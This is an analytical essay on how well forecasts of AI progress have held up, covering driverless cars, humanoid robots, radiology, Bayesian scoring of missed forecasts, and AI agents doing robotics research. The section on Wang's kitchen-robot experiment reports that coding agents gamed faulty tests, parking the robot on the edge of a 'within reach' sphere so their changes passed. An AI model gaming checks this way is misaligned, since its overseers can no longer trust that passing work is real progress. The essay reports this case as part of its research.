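A "no earlier than" prediction is safe for a sceptic because it fails only if the event happens before the stated date. If robots first help elderly people out of bed in 2060, "no earlier than 2028" will still be correct. Since new technology usually arrives late, anyone who makes only such predictions will be right most of the time. These predictions test judgement only when other people expect the event sooner. Brooks showed good judgement about driverless taxis in many cities, because when he wrote, carmakers had been promising self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest.

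Brooks himself doesn't always treat these dates as lower limits. He predicted that robots able to find their way around almost any American home would arrive as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now says both predictions are "in real danger", because no laboratory had demonstrated the ability by mid-2026. Since a delay can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong, he seems to have also meant the dates as rough estimates of when the robots would arrive. That would explain how he can mark nearly all his predictions correct and still call himself too optimistic.

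His "by" dates are a harder test, and he has done less well on them. He expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but both companies offering them have paused their flights. He also expected a major city to clear human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks this very unlikely. He did predict that a generally recognised successor to deep learning as AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that successor. He admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date.

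### Brooks as his own judge

Brooks judges his own forecasts, so he also decides what counts. In his view, Waymo hasn't delivered what companies were promising in 2018, since its cars still depend on people. Besides the remote staff, he mentions gig workers who go out to stuck cars, for example to shut a door that a passenger left open. He contrasts this with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators.

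For the prediction about 50 cities, Brooks relaxed this standard and agreed to count services like Waymo's, but this didn't change the result because Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. He kept the standard for the prediction about taxis between any two points, which is probably the most important prediction about self-driving cars on his list. If Waymo's service counts for that prediction, he was too pessimistic by at least several years.

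He is more convincing about flying cars. He predicted that nobody would be able to simply buy one before 2036. He reports that one company has sold six single-seat electric aircraft for $4 million each. But they have no wheels and can't move along the ground, so it is reasonable not to count them as cars.

A scorecard also leaves out predictions that a forecaster never published. Brooks didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which it launched 46 times in the first eight years and 582 times in the first sixteen. He calls this a very high rate of growth for such complex technology, but it doesn't count against him because he had made no prediction about it. His belief that Bitcoin would collapse to $200 doesn't count either, because he decided he knew too little about the subject to publish it.

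### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of AI's best-known successes arrived much earlier than people expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that computers might need another ten years to beat the top players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, in March 2016. The first AI Impacts survey began two months later, so it asked experts when a program would meet the harder test of winning after playing only as many practice games as a human professional. Their answer was about 2034.

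DeepMind, which also developed AlphaGo, surprised many biologists in 2020 when its program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Their surprise is weaker evidence about forecasting, because people can be surprised by a result without having predicted when it would happen.

The best-documented forecasts that proved too slow are in mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The 2016 survey had predicted that AI would not master the Putnam, another mathematics contest with known answers, until 2050.

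Todd compares more recent forecasts with results. Many of the forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. In 2025 Todd told the panel that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to have an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April.

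In Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

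These errors support the general-factor forecast in the fields that its index covers. Todd says his own forecasts were too slow because he expected the faster progress after 2024 to fall partly back to its earlier rate. Extending the newer trend would have worked better. But almost all of these forecasts concern work on a computer, usually with answers that are easy to check. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So people underestimated progress on benchmarks, were roughly right about the economy and overestimated progress in robotics, and no single correction to the pace of AI would fix all three forecasts.

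### What forecasters gain from an early date

Some forecasters profit from predicting early dates. Musk was selling cars, and buyers will pay more for a car they expect to drive itself soon. Zimmer was competing with Uber for investors when he promised driverless rides, and 1X takes orders for a robot that still needs a remote operator for much of the housework. A company may also set an early date to hurry its own engineers. Missing such a date may show only that the company exaggerated, not that anyone reasoned badly from AI progress.

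Academics have had the opposite incentive. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), AI researchers had earned a bad reputation by promising too much, and the field became much more cautious after the "AI winters" that followed. Hinton didn't share that caution. Sceptics can also have a commercial interest, as Brooks does. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had less reason to exaggerate in either direction, since nobody would quote their individual dates.

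Motives can't explain everything, because the heads of AI companies also use bold forecasts to raise money, yet Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Musk's self-driving Tesla, due in 2018, is already eight years late. Todd has an interest in this result, since he argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and others would choose different examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss. Still, the gap between 18 months and eight years seems too large for a difference in honesty alone to explain, which suggests that the field matters too.

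### How much three misses prove

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a miss should change somebody's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast like Hinton's or Ford's has a 0.3 chance of missing its date if the general-factor model is right, and a 0.8 chance if the bottleneck model is right. Each independent miss then multiplies the odds in favour of bottlenecks by

0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.67

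If someone starts with even odds on the bottleneck model, the three misses in driving, housework and radiology raise those odds to 2.67³, or about 19 to 1, which is a 95% probability.

This assumes that the misses are independent. If one shared cause made all three forecasts fail, the second and third misses add no evidence beyond the first, and the odds rise only to 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%. With two separate causes, the probability would be 88%.

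The three failures seem to have more than one cause, but not three fully separate ones. After deep learning's success with images, many people became too confident at the same time, and the long tail of rare situations is a problem in all three fields. Other causes were specific to each case. Robots lacked data on movement, Ford gave up partly because it didn't expect a profit soon, and radiologists kept their jobs partly because doctors ordered more scans.

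The forecasters' motives weaken this evidence further. If companies exaggerate, their forecasts will often miss even when the general-factor model is right. If the chance of such a miss is 0.6 rather than 0.3, the probability that the model is wrong after three independent misses is about 70% rather than 95%.

### Forgotten successes

The calculation also assumes that somebody chose the three forecasts before knowing how they would turn out, but people remember them because they failed. If experts and executives made more forecasts like these, and critics will always pick out three misses when there are at least three to find, then the three misses are much weaker evidence.

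| Similar forecasts made | Chance of at least three misses, general-factor model | Chance of at least three misses, bottleneck model | Probability of bottlenecks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 51% | 95% |
| 5 | 16% | 94% | 85% |
| 10 | 62% | Almost 100% | 62% |
| 20 | 96% | Almost 100% | 51% |

With 20 forecasts, critics could almost certainly find three failures under either model, so finding them is very little evidence for one model over the other. The successes need to be counted too. With the same invented numbers, a forecast that comes true multiplies the odds in favour of the general factor by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, which more than offsets the effect of a miss. Counting three forgotten successes along with the three misses would leave the bottleneck model with a probability of only 31%.

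Collections of striking predictions don't solve this problem. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" public forecasts about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one came true and four missed, including Hinton's. People may have noticed many of those forecasts because they were extreme. A better method is to fix the questions first, as Dean and Lifland (2025) did for *AI 2025 Forecasts*. They collected predictions about the coming year from 421 people and promised to resolve all of them when it ended.

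The successes weighed against these failures also have to be dated forecasts about physical or safety-critical work. Programs that solved mathematics problems ahead of schedule can't offset Ford's missed forecast of self-driving cars, because both models allow for fast progress on a computer. Some forecasts about physical or safety-critical work have probably come true without anyone remembering them as forecasts. Robot vacuums, for example, fit Gates's picture of single-chore machines.

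The 2016 survey is the best protection against this selection, because the researchers chose its milestones before anyone knew the outcomes. There, too, robotics progressed more slowly than expected, while text and code progressed faster. The famous misses therefore aren't just exceptions in a field where such forecasts usually come true. But the survey included only a few robot tasks, and the same enthusiasm for deep learning may have influenced its respondents. With the invented numbers, a reasonable answer is closer to 73% than to 95%.

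## Present forecasts for robots and safety-critical work

Forecasts for robots have become bolder since 2016, and some come from people whose earlier predictions did not come true on time. In May 2026 Elon Musk told Forbes that the world would have at least 100 million humanoid robots within five years, and perhaps a billion. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) compares this with an estimate from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that makers sold 36,000 in the first half of 2026. Only 6,000 of those were full-size humanoids running on AI, and the rest included small, wheeled and pre-programmed models.

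If sales for the whole of 2026 come to 72,000, they would have to quadruple every year through 2031 for cumulative sales to reach 100 million. If only full-size robots are counted, sales would have to grow almost sixfold every year.

### Humanoid makers and their investors

Tesla's plan would supply only a small part of Musk's 100 million. According to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), Tesla has begun making Optimus robots on a production line in California and aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. At that rate, Tesla would make more in two weeks than the world bought in the first half of 2026, but only about 4 million in four years.

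Musk was more careful with investors, warning that growth would be slow and that reliability was still a central obstacle. He called the present stage "early production", according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçti* (2026). Tesla is keeping this year's robots in-house for testing and data collection. It then plans to lease robots to other companies, starting with those that have similar factories and warehouses.

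J.P. Morgan expects American production of humanoids to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, according to The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026). Output would grow by 30% to 38% a year between those dates, close to the 38% a year that Brooks calculates for SpaceX's unusually fast growth in Falcon 9 launches. The bank's forecast is therefore ambitious but, unlike Musk's, has a precedent. The bank also lists the obstacles, which are hands, actuators (the motors that move the joints), the robot's "brain" and production capacity.

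Hardly any of this volume is meant for homes. J.P. Morgan writes about manufacturing, logistics and warehousing, and an analyst in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) lists industry, tourism, research and education. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, or more than 30 times J.P. Morgan's figure for American output that year.

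Even current sales are uncertain because the counts cover different machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025 (Tuoi Tre News, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Global Times reports that Chinese makers alone shipped 14,400 that year, about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. Brooks has predicted that makers will give their robots wheels and simple grippers and still call them humanoids. Frost & Sullivan's total already includes wheeled models, so Musk's number could become easier to reach even if no robot gains useful hands.

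### Brooks's predictions to 2036, and forecasts for cars and medicine

In 2025, Brooks published five predictions that run to 1 January 2036. In the one on humanoids, he writes that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. He sets no threshold for "pathetic" and allows that robot hands may improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong. Holson's 15 household tests could provide a threshold. Brooks would be wrong if, by 2036, a robot on sale had passed, say, ten of them in front of an independent judge.

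Brooks predicts that Waymo, and to a lesser extent Zoox, will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and that the rate of human intervention will determine whether they make money. He may be overrating the importance of that rate, because vehicle prices and miles driven without passengers probably already matter more to Waymo than remote assistance does. But he also counts the work of people who clean, charge and rescue the cars as intervention.

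An older prediction by Brooks is easier to check. He expects that driverless taxis will not operate on every street of two small, old districts, Cambridgeport in Massachusetts and Greenwich Village in New York, until at least 2035. If a company covers both sooner, he will have been too pessimistic.

The forecasts for medicine are more modest. Langlotz predicts that AI will cut radiologists' hours by about a third within five years. His forecast is one of the few in the three fields that includes a range.

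### General AI that leaves out physical work

Some forecasts of "general AI" could come true even if no robot can clear a table. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its experts about AI that outperforms professionals in mainly non-physical occupations. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that forecasters there gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Another common definition of general AI, a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks, includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing.

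Applying the forecast date for the exam questions to nursing repeats the mistake of generalizing from one skill to a whole job. Fast growth on benchmarks can lead to the same mistake. METR suggested in 2025 that within five years AI might handle tasks that take people days to weeks, even in fields where it could replace people only for seconds to minutes at the time. But at the rate METR measured for Tesla's driving software, five years would bring three doublings, or an eightfold improvement.

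### Why the old misses might no longer count

When people cite the missed predictions of 2016, optimists can reasonably reply that developers now build these systems differently. Engineers used to assemble the software for a robot or driverless car from separate programs for recognising objects, planning and moving, connected by hand-written rules. A single model now learns the connections too, so better data can improve the whole system at once. The large gain that the robotics company Figure got from pretraining on video supports this.

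A failed experiment provides more support. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had AI agents improve a simulated kitchen robot that had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The robot's vision programs could find shelves but not identify the top one. The agents tried to compensate with geometric rules, which grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds, but the robot still often chose the shelf below. When Wang tried a vision-language model on a handful of recorded views, it seemed able to identify the top shelf directly.

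The argument is therefore strong where the robot has to understand what somebody wants, but weaker for precise movement, where GPT-6 Astra did badly on RoboDojo. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a general model doesn't remove the work of building a product. Social media companies use very general learning methods to recommend posts, yet their recommendation systems can contain around a million lines of ordinary code.

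Waymo provides 500,000 robotaxi rides a week, so anyone who said it could never be done was wrong. Some argue that the forecasters of 2016 were therefore wrong only about the date, but the date was most of what Ford was promising, and the service that arrived is narrower than the one people expected. A technology that misses its forecast date may also never arrive. Brooks notes that the last companies building the Hyperloop, a proposed system of high-speed travel through tubes, have gone out of business.

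### AI that does the robotics research

The most important new argument since 2016 is that AI systems may do the research and engineering that robotics still needs. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the leading AI laboratories will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated staff. If even a small share worked on robots, the field would have far more researchers than ever before.

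The best evidence comes from *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents (language models that write and run programs) did research on real robot arms. With human guidance, the agents first built a testing system for each task that reset the scene, judged whether the robot had succeeded and stopped unsafe movements. They then worked alone, reading papers, changing the training code, running the robots, studying the recordings and trying again. They reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

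That figure allows the robot eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a chance p of success on each would need

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99, so p ≈ 0.44

and a 44% success rate per try would be enough. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, because the robot can react to its last failure, and that recovering from mistakes is a useful skill in itself. It is, but not for a robot holding a wine glass.

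The experiment also measured how much harder the physical world is. All three of the coding agents they tested learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed with a real robot, because friction and the block's movements varied from one trial to the next. Adding robots helped less than one might hope. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for this task from about five hours to two. If part of the time shrinks in proportion to the number of robots, n, and the rest is fixed, then

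time = A / n + B

with A at about 3.4 hours and B at about 1.6. Even an unlimited number of robots would not get below 1.6 hours. This is a rough estimate from two points, and much of the fixed part was probably time the agents spent writing code and reading each other's results, which faster models could shorten.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls ENPIRE a "crude self-improvement loop" in *Import AI 463* (2026). Such a loop can stall. Over 123 rounds and several weeks, the agents working on Wang's kitchen robot kept producing changes that passed their tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

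The agents' one real discovery was that the mustard and mayonnaise started out of view. They worked this out from the failures, asked for a program that chooses where to look, fixed a bug in it, and had the robot searching the kitchen by round 16. After that, most of their changes concerned the first step of the task, because the robot rarely reached the later ones. They also learned to satisfy faulty tests. When the testing program treated everything within a certain sphere as "within reach", the agents had the robot park exactly on the sphere's surface. People had to repair the testing system about twice for every change it accepted.

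Wang attributes the difference from software to feedback. A failed software test usually shows what went wrong, and the agent can edit the code responsible and rerun the test easily and exactly. In robotics, somebody has to build the tools for this first. Wang ran the experiment only once, in one simulator and without a comparison group, so a better agent might have succeeded. The experiment still failed after Wang switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra partway through, but Wang also lowered the reasoning effort.

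The two experiments are compatible. AI agents can already quickly improve a robot's performance on a short task when people have helped build a reliable test of success, but few household chores have such a test. Neither experiment shows AI designing better robot hands, and hands are the first obstacle on J.P. Morgan's list. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a design that works in simulation, a machine that somebody has built and a robot that redesigns itself are different kinds of evidence.

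### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if methods improve very quickly. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products, and the slower process in which people and organisations start to use them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for the final stage.

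Their main example contrasts driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better training data. This took AlphaZero a few hours and driverless cars more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved reliable. AI that has to learn from experiments on patients or the public faces the same limit.

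They also cite a program that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

This example supports their point about testing better than their point about speed, because hospitals were using the program before anyone discovered how poor it was. The early mammography software that Medicare subsidised spread the same way. AI adoption in safety-critical work isn't always slow, but it seems to be when a regulator demands evidence or when failures are public, as with cars.

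Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* mostly accept its claim that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees with that claim but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's overall impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the word "normal", since Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find the framework useful for economics but remain unconvinced by their views on safety.

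A harder objection is that people did all the adapting in Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to work out a new layout around production lines. If AI can design the layout, train the staff and write the software, adapting might take much less time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and that each organisation has to acquire it by trial and error. That is plausible, but they give no probabilities, so their forecast of "decades" is about as hard to score as Brooks's term "pathetic".

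### Which steps AI could shorten

The dispute becomes more manageable when one asks about each step between capability and job separately.

| Step | What more capable AI could shorten | What it could shorten little |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of skill | Robot design, training code, practice in simulation | Recording touch and force on real objects |
| Reliability | Analysis of failures, simulation of known rare events | Finding failures nobody thought to simulate |
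| Proof of safety | Trial design, recruitment, data analysis | Observed miles, patient follow-up |
| Rollout | Cheaper designs, factory planning, permit applications | Construction, official decisions |
| Change in jobs | New ways to organise the work | Laws, contracts, insurance, habits |

More money can speed up the collection of test miles, but it can't shorten patient follow-up. A company with twice as many cars collects 275 million miles in half the time. With many more clinics and instant analysis, the MASAI screening trial might have finished in a little over two years instead of almost five, but even enrolling a million women would not have shortened its two-year follow-up. Regulators could accept an earlier measure, such as the number of cancers found at screening, but then they would not know how many of those cancers mattered.

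The last step depends on what else the worker does. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect and repair the truck, secure the load, keep food cold and deal with paperwork. Even if a truck drives itself on the highway, somebody still has to do these tasks.

### Forecasting each step separately

To apply this list, a forecaster first writes a claim that two people who disagree about AI would score the same way. An example is that by the end of 2031, at least 1% of American households, or about 1.3 million, will have a robot that does three named chores every week with less than an hour of teleoperation a month.

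The next task is to give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. This accounts for links between the steps. If five steps each have a 50% chance of being complete by 2031 and are independent, the chance that all five are complete is only 3%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it is 50%. The numbers below are invented.

| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Low | Middle | High |
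|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do the three chores in unfamiliar homes | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| They rarely fail or need an operator | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Regulators and insurers accept them around children | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Makers build and sell 1.3 million to households | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |

The total range is somewhat too wide because it assumes that the forecaster is either too optimistic about every step or too pessimistic about every step. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which step matters most. If a better general model made the first two steps certain, the middle estimate would rise only from 3% to 7%, because the factories would still be missing. Someone who disagrees with the 3% would therefore have a stronger case arguing about production than about benchmarks.

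A known weakness of this method is that multiplying the probabilities of enough steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Forecasters tend to forget how much success at one step helps the next. If robots did housework reliably, investors would pay for factories much faster, so 10% might be too low. Keeping the list of steps short helps, as does comparing the result with how fast similar products have spread.

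Precise questions can also be too narrow, and Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about the exam questions on Metaculus. Forecasters who ask one question about each step don't have to choose between a question that is easy to score and one that matters.

| Field | Ability | Use | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robots | Passes ten of Holson's 15 tests before an independent judge | Households with a robot that needs under an hour of teleoperation a month | Paid hours of cleaning and home care |
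| Driverless cars | Stops that need remote help, per 1,000 miles | Weekly rides with nobody at the wheel | Paid hours of taxi and ride-hailing drivers |
| Radiology | Findings missed on whole scans, compared with radiologists | Share of scans that no radiologist reads | Radiologists' hours per scan |

Each question needs a date, a range and a named source for the answer before the forecaster knows the result.
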